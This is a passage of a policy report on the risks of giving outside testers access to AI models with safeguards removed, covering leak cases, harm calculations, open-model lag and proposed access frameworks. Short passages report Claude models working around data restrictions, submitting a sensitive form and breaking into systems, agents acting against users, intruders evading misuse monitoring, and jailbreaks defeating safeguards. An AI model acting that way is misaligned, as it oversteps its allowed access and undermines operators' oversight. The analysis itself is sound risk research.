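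Independent evidence about Anthropic's incidents is still limited. Anthropic signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an investigation of at least eight weeks, but METR doesn't appear to have published its findings by early December. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a separate METR assessment based only on Anthropic's internal report.

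The behaviour also occurs outside formal tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, some involving American government websites, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form that it shouldn't have or worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic says these cases had minimal impact. Vetted customers also use Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and in August Anthropic was still developing a version of its testing practices for these customers.

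## Cases in which restricted access or weights leaked

Even a well-behaved model without safeguards can lead to harm if someone gains access to it without permission. In the best-documented leaks of restricted AI models, the weights of a Meta research model spread across the internet in 2023, and a group of unauthorised users gained access to one of Anthropic's most capable models in April 2026. Neither case involved a helpful-only version lent to an outside tester. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards in the testing incidents of summer 2026, but the harm came from the models' actions rather than a leak.

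### How a leak could stay secret

None of the best-known leaks involved a helpful-only model, but this is weak evidence that testers keep such models secure. A leak may go unnoticed, or someone may notice it and not disclose it.

A thief who uses a tester's account can pass for the tester, especially if the developer keeps no record of the tester's exchanges with the model. Even with full records, the developer may be slow to discover a problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a January break-in by one of its models that staff found only in August, while they were gathering transcripts for METR.

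Testers and developers also have reasons to keep quiet about leaks. A tester that admits to losing control of an account may not get another model, and the developer would have to explain why it had given outsiders a version with no refusals. American officials should learn of leaks through the reporting duty that President Trump's AI task force announced in October 2026, but they don't have to tell the public. CAISI does some of its testing in classified settings, and the government might classify a leak from those too.

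### Meta's LLaMA weights

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. Researchers applied individually for the weights and could use them only for non-commercial work. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta had made the model available to approved researchers and government organisations.

Approved applicants could download LLaMA's weights and run them on their own machines. According to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*, the model leaked a week after Meta began taking requests. On 3 March someone posted it on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a file that lets people download from one another rather than from a central server.

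This leak was public from the start, so nobody had to detect it, but nobody could reverse it either. In a letter to Meta that June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked whether the company had sent takedown notices (US Senate, 2023). Such notices can get links removed, but they can't delete the copies people already have.

LLaMA had very few safeguards against misuse. The senators gave the example of a note posing as someone's son to ask for money, which LLaMA wrote and ChatGPT refused to write. But LLaMA wasn't a helpful-only model in the usual sense, because it had only been pretrained and followed instructions poorly. Others could train it to follow instructions, as Stanford researchers did when they turned it into a chatbot called Alpaca. The leak therefore gave the public most of what it needed to make a helpful-only model, though a weak one by today's standards.

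The senators' June letter contains little evidence of actual harm. They cited people who used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there, but spam, fraud and malware were still only fears. Meta said it would continue its open research, and it later published the weights of newer Llama models itself. It could tolerate the leak because it was willing to make such models public anyway, whereas a developer would not be willing to publish a helpful-only version of its strongest model.

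The senators also asked whether Meta had considered keeping the model on its own servers or in a sandbox it controlled. Developers now generally give testers hosted access, so testers usually have no weights to post.

### The contractor's route to Mythos Preview

Access to a hosted model can also leak. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and restricted it to about 40 companies. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter.

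The users got in through a system reserved for the small number of outside vendors that help Anthropic develop models. One user worked for an Anthropic contractor and had access to the system for that job, according to Citizen Digital's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026).

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that the group found the model by guessing its online location from what they knew of Anthropic's past practices. Hackers had earlier obtained the information about those practices from Mercor, one of the two firms Anthropic used to recruit participants for its Opus 4 trial.

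Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that the hackers had got into Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that others had already compromised. They allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including the personal details of people Mercor had recruited. These accounts don't connect the theft with the Opus 4 trial, but an attacker could use a recruiter's files to find out which people have worked with a model without safeguards.

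It is unclear when Anthropic first noticed the intruders. Its spokesperson said the company was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access", which suggests that it learned of the access from someone outside the company. Anthropic confirmed the investigation to CBS News a day after Bloomberg's story (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). If the reporting did alert the company, the group had used the model undetected for about two weeks.

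Tom's Hardware reports that the group avoided cybersecurity requests and asked for simple things such as websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't discover it and cut off its access. Anthropic's system card for the model describes monitoring for three categories of cyber misuse, from clearly prohibited work such as writing computer worms to routine searches for vulnerabilities. A request for a website falls into none of these, so an intruder who makes only harmless requests can look like any other user.

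Anthropic could end the group's access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. Anthropic told CBS News that it had detected no breach beyond the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems, and no report suggests that the group copied the weights. But Bloomberg reported that the group was still using the model when its story came out, and Anthropic did not initially say how many users there were or when their access would end.

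David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also thought China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily the forum users had got in. He is right that leaks are more likely when more people have access, but this one reportedly came through a worker at a contractor, and a shorter list of partner companies would not have closed that route.

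The group may already have had a version with some safeguards off. Anthropic's classifiers monitored partners' use of Mythos Preview but did not block any of it, so that defenders could do their work. The system card's description of these measures doesn't cover the vendor environment. If the settings there were the same, the group had the equivalent of a released model with its cyber filters off, though the model may still have refused some requests because of its training.

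### Business software as a way in

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had broken into some of Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws.

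The fullest account is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Washington Post's. In it, Anthropic said that Cathedral spent days attacking Anthropic's own software without success, then turned to commercial tools that many companies use for administration and sales. Through those tools, Cathedral reached meeting notes, salary details and internal chats about advanced models. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. The model weights were not affected.

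Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not fully following the programme's rules. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Both sides agree on the route of access, so their dispute matters little here. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the coding company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post. He said that connected outside applications are a problem everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

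Cathedral found no model, but the information it reached could help someone else find one. The Mythos group had needed only a contractor's access and some knowledge of how Anthropic arranged its systems, and internal chats about models are a likely source of that knowledge. Like a supplier, an outside tester has a working connection to the developer, and its email, chat and file storage may be easier to break into than the developer's own software.

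### If the lost model had been helpful-only

| Case | What outsiders obtained | Safeguards | Time to notice | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | No refusal training; no filters on downloaded copies | Public at once, a week after requests opened | No |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | Hosted access | For partners, cyber classifiers monitored but didn't block; vendor settings not described | Apparently two weeks | Access yes, answers no |
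| Cathedral, 2026 | Business data, no model | Not applicable | Some activity flagged the same day | Access yes, knowledge of the data no |

Whether stolen weights are from a helpful-only model matters less than one might expect. The thief escapes the developer's filters, monitoring and bans with any version, and a skilled thief can remove the trained refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss-120b.

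A helpful-only copy would save a thief the work of removing the model's refusals. This matters most if the thief is a small group without the skill or computing power to retrain a large model. It matters less in a public leak like LLaMA's, where one capable person could remove the refusals and post the result for everyone else. In either case, the model's abilities would matter far more than its refusals, so the theft of a current leading model with its safeguards intact would be much worse than the leak of LLaMA, which had none.

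With hosted access, the version matters a great deal because someone who can only send prompts can't retrain the model. Whatever refusals and filters it has stay in place unless they find a jailbreak. If the forum users had reached a helpful-only Mythos Preview, they could have asked for help with a virus or a chemical weapon and got an answer immediately. In Anthropic's trial, biologists with that version had 16 hours to write a protocol. Two weeks of undetected access, at eight hours per working day, is 80 hours.

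The loss would also have been harder to detect from the requests. Testers usually need the classifiers off, and if monitoring for misuse were off too, the intruders would have had no reason to confine themselves to websites. Even with monitoring on, their questions about pathogens would have resembled a tester's. The developer would have needed other signs, such as a login from an unfamiliar place or use at odd hours.

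Those signs should be clearer for a helpful-only model, because perhaps a dozen people at a testing firm use it for a few days, whereas Lindner estimated that thousands had access to Mythos Preview. A developer can check a dozen users individually, restrict them to known machines and close the account when the test ends. These steps should make an intrusion like the one in April less likely and shorter, though each hour of it would be more dangerous. The developer loses most of that advantage if it puts the helpful-only version in a shared vendor environment under a predictable name. This risk is plausible, since Tom's Hardware reports that the April breach may have exposed a number of Anthropic's proprietary models.

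Access for vetted customers falls between the two. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Someone who took over a partner's account would face fewer filters than the public does, but the model would still refuse requests it was trained to refuse.

An intruder who repeated Cathedral's attack on a testing firm might not need the model. If the firm keeps its transcripts and graded answers in ordinary business software, the intruder could take the most dangerous test results, already sorted by quality.

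### Why the cases give no leak rate

Calculating a leak rate requires knowing how many testers had access and how many of them let it leak, and neither number is public. The senators had to ask Meta how many researchers it had approved for LLaMA, and one leak among 50 recipients would be a far higher rate than one among 5,000. Lindner's figure of thousands for Mythos Preview is a guess, and it counts employees of partner companies, although the leak reportedly happened through a contractor.

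The count of leaks includes only cases that became public, so it over-represents famous models, intruders who talk to journalists and weights that turn up on open forums. A government that stole a helpful-only model would not talk to journalists or post the weights, so the count could miss the theft.

A record of no leaks among testers would not establish how likely leaks are either. Even if all of CAISI's first 40 evaluations had used models without safeguards, and it were certain that none had leaked, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 7% per evaluation, at the 95% confidence level.

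The leak rate under one access arrangement can't be applied to another. Meta sent out files that any recipient could copy, and Anthropic's vendor system let a contractor's worker access a model without authorization. A government laboratory that tests a hosted model on locked-down machines has neither weakness.

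## Estimating the harm a leaked variant would add

Nobody knows how often testers lose control of a model, but a developer can still calculate how much a test must improve its decisions to justify a given risk. The calculation compares two expected harms, each of which is the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by its severity.

### Comparing the benefit with the risk

One of these harms comes from a wrong release decision, in which a developer underestimates a model and releases it with safeguards that are too weak. The other comes from a loss, in which someone gets hold of a tester's variant without permission. Giving a tester access is worthwhile if

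fall in the chance of a wrong decision × harm of a wrong decision > chance of a loss × added harm of a loss

A stolen variant adds only the harm that the thief couldn't have done with other tools. If a criminal uses it to write a scam email that a free model would have written just as well, the theft has added no harm.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose five testers each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing the variant, and a loss does a tenth as much harm as a wrong release. The chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The expected harm is a tenth of that, equivalent to a 0.49% chance of a wrong release. To offset this harm, access must cut the chance of a wrong release by about half a percentage point, for example from 2% to 1.5%.

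Only the ratio between the two harms affects the answer, so the developer doesn't have to express either in lives or money. It does have to use the same period for the risks and benefits of testing. The 4.9% covers a year, so if the five testers help with four release decisions in that year, each test has to cut the chance of error by only about 0.12 percentage points. This assumes that lending four models is no riskier than lending one, which is optimistic.

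A fuller estimate would also include the benefit of testing that keeps a developer from holding back a safe model. It would also include the harm a model may do on its own during a test, as happened in the summer of 2026.

### Changing the numbers

Each row below changes one invented number and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Chance of at least one loss | Harm of a loss ÷ harm of a wrong release | Cut in the chance of error needed (percentage points) |
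|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| One tester instead of five | 1.0% | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 20 testers | 18.2% | 0.1 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% chance of loss per tester | 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 5% chance of loss per tester | 22.6% | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| A loss does a hundredth of the harm | 4.9% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| A loss does as much harm as a wrong release | 4.9% | 1 | 4.9 |

Access can prevent only the errors the developer would have made without it. Suppose tests with safeguards on leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous for one model in ten, and the developer decides wrongly in a fifth of those cases. The developer's overall chance of error is then 2%. If tests on a helpful-only model catch half of those errors, access cuts that chance by one percentage point, about twice the reduction required in the first row. With 20 testers, the tests would have to catch about nine in ten of the errors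 to meet the requirement.

For many models the benefit is zero. For example, OpenAI's decision about biology for GPT-5.4 didn't depend on the exact score. The benefit is also lost if the results arrive after the release or the developer ignores them.

A developer should also consider each tester separately. The fifth tester in the example raises the chance of a loss from 3.9% to 4.9%, so to be worth including, it has to prevent about 0.1 points of error that the first four would have missed. A fifth team that runs much the same tests as the others probably won't, but the only team that understands plant diseases might.

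The chance of a leak depends more on how secure the testers are than on how many there are. If four testers each have a 0.2% chance of leaking the model, the chance that at least one of them does is 0.8%. Adding a fifth tester with a 5% chance raises the total to 5.8%.

### Losses with a shared cause

The calculation so far assumes that a loss at one tester doesn't make a loss at another more likely. That is doubtful, because testers may use the same software or reach the model through the same system. The group that got into Mythos Preview used a system that Anthropic had set up for several outside vendors.

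Suppose all five testers depend so heavily on one system that either all of them lose the variant or none does. If each still has a 1% chance of a loss, the chance of any loss is also 1%, compared with 4.9% if the losses were independent. A shared weakness can therefore make a loss less likely, although each incident is larger. The larger size hardly matters when weights are stolen, since a thief with one copy gains little from four more.

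But a shared system usually adds a risk of its own. If it has a 2% chance of failing, and each tester still has a separate 1% chance of a loss, the overall chance rises to 6.8% and access must cut the chance of error by 0.68 percentage points. A developer that gives all its testers the same login system should compare the risk this adds with the individual risks it removes.

### Stolen passwords and stolen weights

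The added harm depends heavily on how long the thief can use the variant before equally capable tools are freely available. Suppose an equivalent open model, one whose weights anyone can download, appears in 150 days, and the thief does the same amount of harm each day until then. If stolen weights do a tenth of the harm of a wrong release over those 150 days, the figures are as follows.

| What the thief has | Days of use | Harm of a loss ÷ harm of a wrong release | Cut in the chance of error needed (percentage points) |
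|---|---|---|---|
| A password, revoked after one day | 1 | 0.0007 | 0.003 |
| A password, revoked after two weeks | 14 | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| The weights | 150 | 0.1 | 0.49 |

The example probably understates the difference, because a thief with the weights can also retrain the model and pass it on to others.

The assumption of equal daily harm fits hacking better than biology. An attacker who wants to break into hundreds of companies needs the model for weeks. Someone who wants a protocol for producing a virus might get most of what they need on the first day, and would still have it after the developer closed the account. Revoking a password within a day therefore helps less than the table suggests when the variant lacks biological safeguards.

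### What attackers already have

Attackers can already download models that have had their refusals removed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as having their safeguards removed. Many of these are probably small or outdated, so the total shows how common the practice is, not how dangerous the models are. But some are recent. One uploader offers versions of GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese model, and its rival Kimi K3.1, and claims that the GLM version refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

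Hugging Face removed one GLM-5.3 variant that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but similar ones remained. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that removing them merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, said that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everyone was different.

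Some open models barely need modifying. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attempts failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but other testers have had similar results with open models. When Britain's AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model refused a few hacking tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again.

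These models can do real damage. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Criminals also buy purpose-made malicious models and stolen access to commercial ones, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), but much of the AI-written malware researchers find in use is still poor.

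### How far open models are behind

The sooner open models match a leading closed model, the less a thief gains from stealing it. Estimates of how long open models take to catch up range from about two to ten months.

The newest estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures how much earlier a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. A Hugging Face report gives a range of two to five months, according to a summary in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026. The difference in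 scores was about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag in hacking ability appears to be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short tasks as closed models released four months before it, but was nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of that length for the newer GLM-5.3.

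| What the comparison measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 93 days |
| General ability, Hugging Face's autumn report | 2–5 months |
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, open models released from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

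Popular benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn ước tính* (2026) also reports that new results from the testing company Artificial Analysis suggest Chinese open models are weaker than previously estimated.

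All these estimates measure the lag from the closed model's release. But developers lend variants to testers before release, and as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A thief who took a variant a month before release would have a lead one month longer than the published lag.

### How often public safeguards fail

An attacker can also jailbreak a commercial product. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November, reports that all four produced feasible attack plans, two for mass-casualty bombings and two for attacks on the electrical grid. Each platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing or suspending an account, but investigators got past them with common techniques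 and had a plan in less than 12 hours.

The Center for Internet Security, an American nonprofit, had similar results when it tested one jailbreak on three popular platforms in late 2025. Its paper, *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning*, covers subjects such as explosives and attacks on infrastructure.

Neither study gives a failure rate. GAO reports one plan from each platform, but a persistent investigator may fail many times before getting one. GAO also says the information in the plans wasn't new, although the models assembled it in hours rather than the weeks or months it might otherwise have taken.

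Safeguards may hold up better in biology and advanced hacking, where testers most need a helpful-only model, because developers use their strongest classifiers on those subjects. But AISI's experts still found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in about six hours. GAO's result is good evidence that a leaked variant would add little to a plan for a conventional bombing, but much weaker evidence about a plan for a new virus.

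### Why a leak might add very little

If attackers already have all this, a leaked variant may give them only a few months' advantage. A Lawfare commentary argues that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It calls efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and recommends putting more effort into securing computer systems.

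Open models may suit criminals better than a stolen account. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that criminals gain most from agents they can run privately, because these could help at every stage of an attack. With a stolen account, they risk detection every time they use the model, and the developer can cut them off partway through an attack.

On this view, a small benefit is enough to justify access. If losing a variant did a thousandth of the harm of a wrong release, the five testers in the first example would only need to cut the chance of error by 0.005 percentage points.

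### Why the newest variants are different

Testers usually receive a variant because its developer doesn't yet know how dangerous the model is. It is often the developer's most capable model, and no open model can match it. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the open model GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

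An open model that trails the top closed models by only a few months on a general index can still be far less capable at a particular task. Kimi K3, which came out in July, scored higher than GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests of software exploit development. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 achieved the most severe outcome on none of 41 exploit tasks, while the top closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20. An attacker who needed that outcome had no open substitute at the time.

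Newer open models have narrowed this gap, but it isn't clear by how much. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived, and gave GLM-5.3 as the example. Barry's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag implies otherwise. It would put GLM-5.3, which came out in August, level with models from January or February, and Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until April. AISI also warned that the lag it measured doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden improvement it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

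Even a few months' lead can be valuable. Fasano and colleagues say that trusted defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a comparable model. A thief with the same model could have searched for the same flaws before anyone fixed them.

A leak could also do more harm than an open release of the same model, because it helps only the people who have the stolen copy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replied that hospitals can't adapt as fast as criminals, who change tactics within a week. Delangue's argument doesn't apply to a secret theft, even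 if he is right about open models, because the defenders wouldn't have the model.

The argument that a leak would be harmless is weakest in biology, because recent estimates of how far open models lag cover only general ability and hacking. An open model could trail by three months on a general index and by much more in virology, especially if its developer had filtered dangerous material out of its training data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, although Wallace and colleagues found it ineffective for gpt-oss. Few studies show which current open models have such gaps.

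### How the added harm shrinks

A stolen variant loses its advantage as open models catch up. The next example again uses invented numbers. Each month that a thief has a model with no open equivalent causes 2% of the harm of a wrong release. The chance of a loss is still 4.9%, and the thief has the weights.

| When the theft happens | Lag of open models | Months without an equivalent | Cut in the chance of error needed (percentage points) |
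|---|---|---|---|
| One month before release | 3 months | 4 | 0.39 |
| One month before release | 4 months | 5 | 0.49 |
| One month before release | 7 months | 8 | 0.78 |
| One month before release | 10 months | 11 | 1.1 |
| Three months after release | 4 months | 1 | 0.10 |
| Four months after release or later | 4 months | 0 | About 0 |

The added harm may fall sooner than this if the public product is easy to jailbreak, since attackers can get much of the same help from the day of release. It may fall more slowly for attackers with little computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models small enough for consumer hardware take up to a year to match the best closed ones. But those attackers would struggle to run the stolen weights of a very large model, so a stolen password might be more useful to them than the weights.

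The decline applies to each model separately. By the time an open model matches a spring variant, the developer is lending out a stronger one. If the lag stays at four months, every new variant starts with four months of added harm, plus the time before release. The total risk falls only if the lag shrinks or if testers lose access to each variant soon after they finish.

People who argue that a leak would be harmless because everyone will soon have the same abilities tend to overlook that open models also reduce the harm of a wrong release. If criminals will soon have an equally capable open model, a closed model with weak safeguards can't give them much for long either, so there is less reason to care about the tests. If the harm from a leak and the harm from a wrong release both fall by half, their ratio stays the same, and access must still achieve the same cut in errors.

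The table avoids this by keeping the harm of a wrong release fixed. That is reasonable if the developer would notice and correct its mistake well before open models caught up. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025, when it reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found problems. If the mistake would last until open models caught up, a shorter lag would reduce both harms.

### Which numbers are guesses

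| Input | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Number of testers | The developer's own records, which are mostly private |
| Chance of a loss | A guess; the public leaks give no rate |
| Fall in the chance of a wrong decision | Mostly a guess; safeguards can distort test scores, but nobody has published how often better scores change a decision |
| Harm of a wrong release | A guess |
| Harm per month of a stolen variant | A guess |
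| Time until an open model catches up | Several measurements for general ability and hacking, little for biology |
| Ease of jailbreaking public products | Successful demonstrations, but no general failure rate |

Experts have ranked the risks of different levels of access to AI models. In *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, Brammer (2023) sorted access into seven levels, from fully closed to fully open, and concluded that the risk of malicious use rises with each step towards openness. Because data were scarce, she relied partly on the judgement of a working group. Hurel and colleagues later drew on expert consultations to build a risk matrix. A ranking supports the view that lending testers a model's weights is riskier than giving them hosted access, but it can't show whether the chance of a loss is 0.1% or 5%.

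The lag is the best-measured of these inputs, but several of the guessed inputs affect the result more. Increasing the lag from three months to ten raises the required cut in errors from 0.39 to 1.1 points, less than threefold. Increasing the chance of a loss from 0.1% to 5% per tester raises the required cut about 45-fold, and assuming the loss of a copy of the weights instead of a password that the developer revokes in a day raises it 150-fold.

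## What experts propose: who should get access and under what protections

No one has measured the rate of misuse or leaks, so proposals about access depend mostly on expert judgement. That judgement is useful evidence, because people who secure computer systems or test models for a living know which controls tend to fail. But Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical, and none of their real-world examples involves an outside evaluator misusing a model during a test.

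The groups behind these papers also overlap. At least five people whom Hurel and colleagues thank for contributing to their taskforce co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues for independent audits of AI companies. So did two of the five people who wrote Charnock and colleagues' paper, from which Hurel and colleagues take their access levels. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups. Many of the experts work for organisations that test models and would gain from wider access.

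### The taskforce's risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025, then asked participants and other specialists to review drafts. The work, which Google supported, leaves out government testers.

The taskforce settled on seven categories of risk. Someone may steal the model, learn enough to rebuild it, tamper with it or get past its safeguards. Sensitive material may leak by accident, an attacker may steal a tester's credentials, or a tester's access may continue after the test ends. The matrix adds a column for "weaponisation", the use of the model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other seven.

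For each combination of risk and access, the matrix gives a rating. "High" means that the access is a primary means of attack, without which the attack would be significantly harder. "Medium" means that it helps meaningfully, and "low" that it contributes little. The paper's summary counts six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows. These four matter most for models without safeguards:

| Type of access | Model theft | Getting past safeguards | Harmful use | Stolen credentials | Access after the test |
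|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading answers | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Not rated |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Tools and environment, including outer filters | Not rated | Medium | Not rated | Not rated | High |

The matrix covers the removal of safety controls in its row on changing a model's internals, and it rates the risk of harmful use there as high. That row describes testers who can retrain the model and might remove its refusals themselves. Outer filters fall under the row on tools and environment, which has no rating for harmful use.

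Neither row fits a tester who receives a model after the developer has removed its safeguards. That tester only sends prompts, which Hurel and colleagues consider one of the least risky types of access overall. But they seem to have rated prompting on the assumption that the model's safeguards are on. They rate the risk that someone gets past the safeguards as high, but a helpful-only model has few left to get past. They rate harmful use as only a medium risk, but for a helpful-only model it should be high by the matrix's own definition, because prompts are the main means of doing harm.

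The matrix's ratings are meant to be indicative and to be revised for particular cases. A developer could therefore add a row for helpful-only models. Without that row, a developer who followed the matrix would probably give these models too little protection.

### Grading access by depth

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which have a similar gap. AL1 lets evaluators send prompts and read answers, AL2 allows a limited view of the model's internals and some retraining, and AL3 gives a full view of the internals. They say no outside evaluator had yet tried AL3 on a closed model. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results.

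Helpful-only models belong to AL1. The paper argues that the European code already calls for access to the least protected version after release, and that giving access before release is probably about as risky. This argument leaves out that someone who steals a model before its release gains a longer lead over open models.

If a developer used a scheme that grades access by depth to decide how much security a tester needs, chat access to a helpful-only model would get the lightest controls despite the danger of misuse. Charnock and colleagues don't recommend using their scheme this way. But they present their example of a malicious evaluator as a misuse of "additional access", even though their scheme includes helpful-only models at the lowest level.

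An earlier paper, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), distinguishes full access to a model's internals from an arrangement in which testers can run any analysis they like but can't copy the weights. This distinction matters for preventing theft of the weights, but to prevent misuse, a developer also needs to record which safeguards are still on. Brundage and colleagues come close to making this point when they list the need for versions without guardrails separately from the depth of access to the product itself.

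Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can probably manage the risks with methods from other industries. Testers could work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers, sign confidentiality agreements and use accounts that close automatically. Charnock's team adds that companies already volunteer for outside tests, which suggests that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks.

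This case is strongest when the concern is theft of weights and company secrets. It is weaker for misuse, because a malicious tester can get the same harmful answers through a secure interface. The argument from volunteering is also weak, since a company mainly considers what it could lose itself, while much of the harm from a leaked variant would fall on other people.

### Wide access for qualified testers

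People who favour wide access argue that a developer has an interest in finding its own model safe. If it also chooses only a few testers, they may miss the same problems it does or hesitate to publish bad results for fear of losing access. A larger and more varied group is more likely to include a specialist who notices an unexpected danger. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* compares AI with medicines, which companies must test under rules set by a regulator.

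*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith, and that they let trusted universities or nonprofits help decide who qualifies. It also describes a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees made it easier to join the company's access programmes, and that others might get no reply. The paper bases this on informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues, which are better evidence that researchers distrust the process than that OpenAI favours people it knows.

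Their proposal concerns products already on sale. It would protect people who look for jailbreaks but wouldn't give them a helpful-only model. Brundage and colleagues go further and say that auditors need versions without guardrails to establish the worst a model could do. METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, with permission to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

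The main objection is that each additional person given a helpful-only model could misuse or lose it. Bucknall and Trager (2023) warn in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* that misuse may be particularly hard to prevent once dangerous abilities have spread.

Supporters can reply that "qualified" may be a demanding standard. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialities, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's status. A team that specialises in plant diseases could then qualify for that subject only. This answers much of the objection, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still asking others to set up the programme and the body. Until both exist, wide access means each developer judges qualifications for itself, which Longpre and colleagues object to.

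### Access for government bodies only

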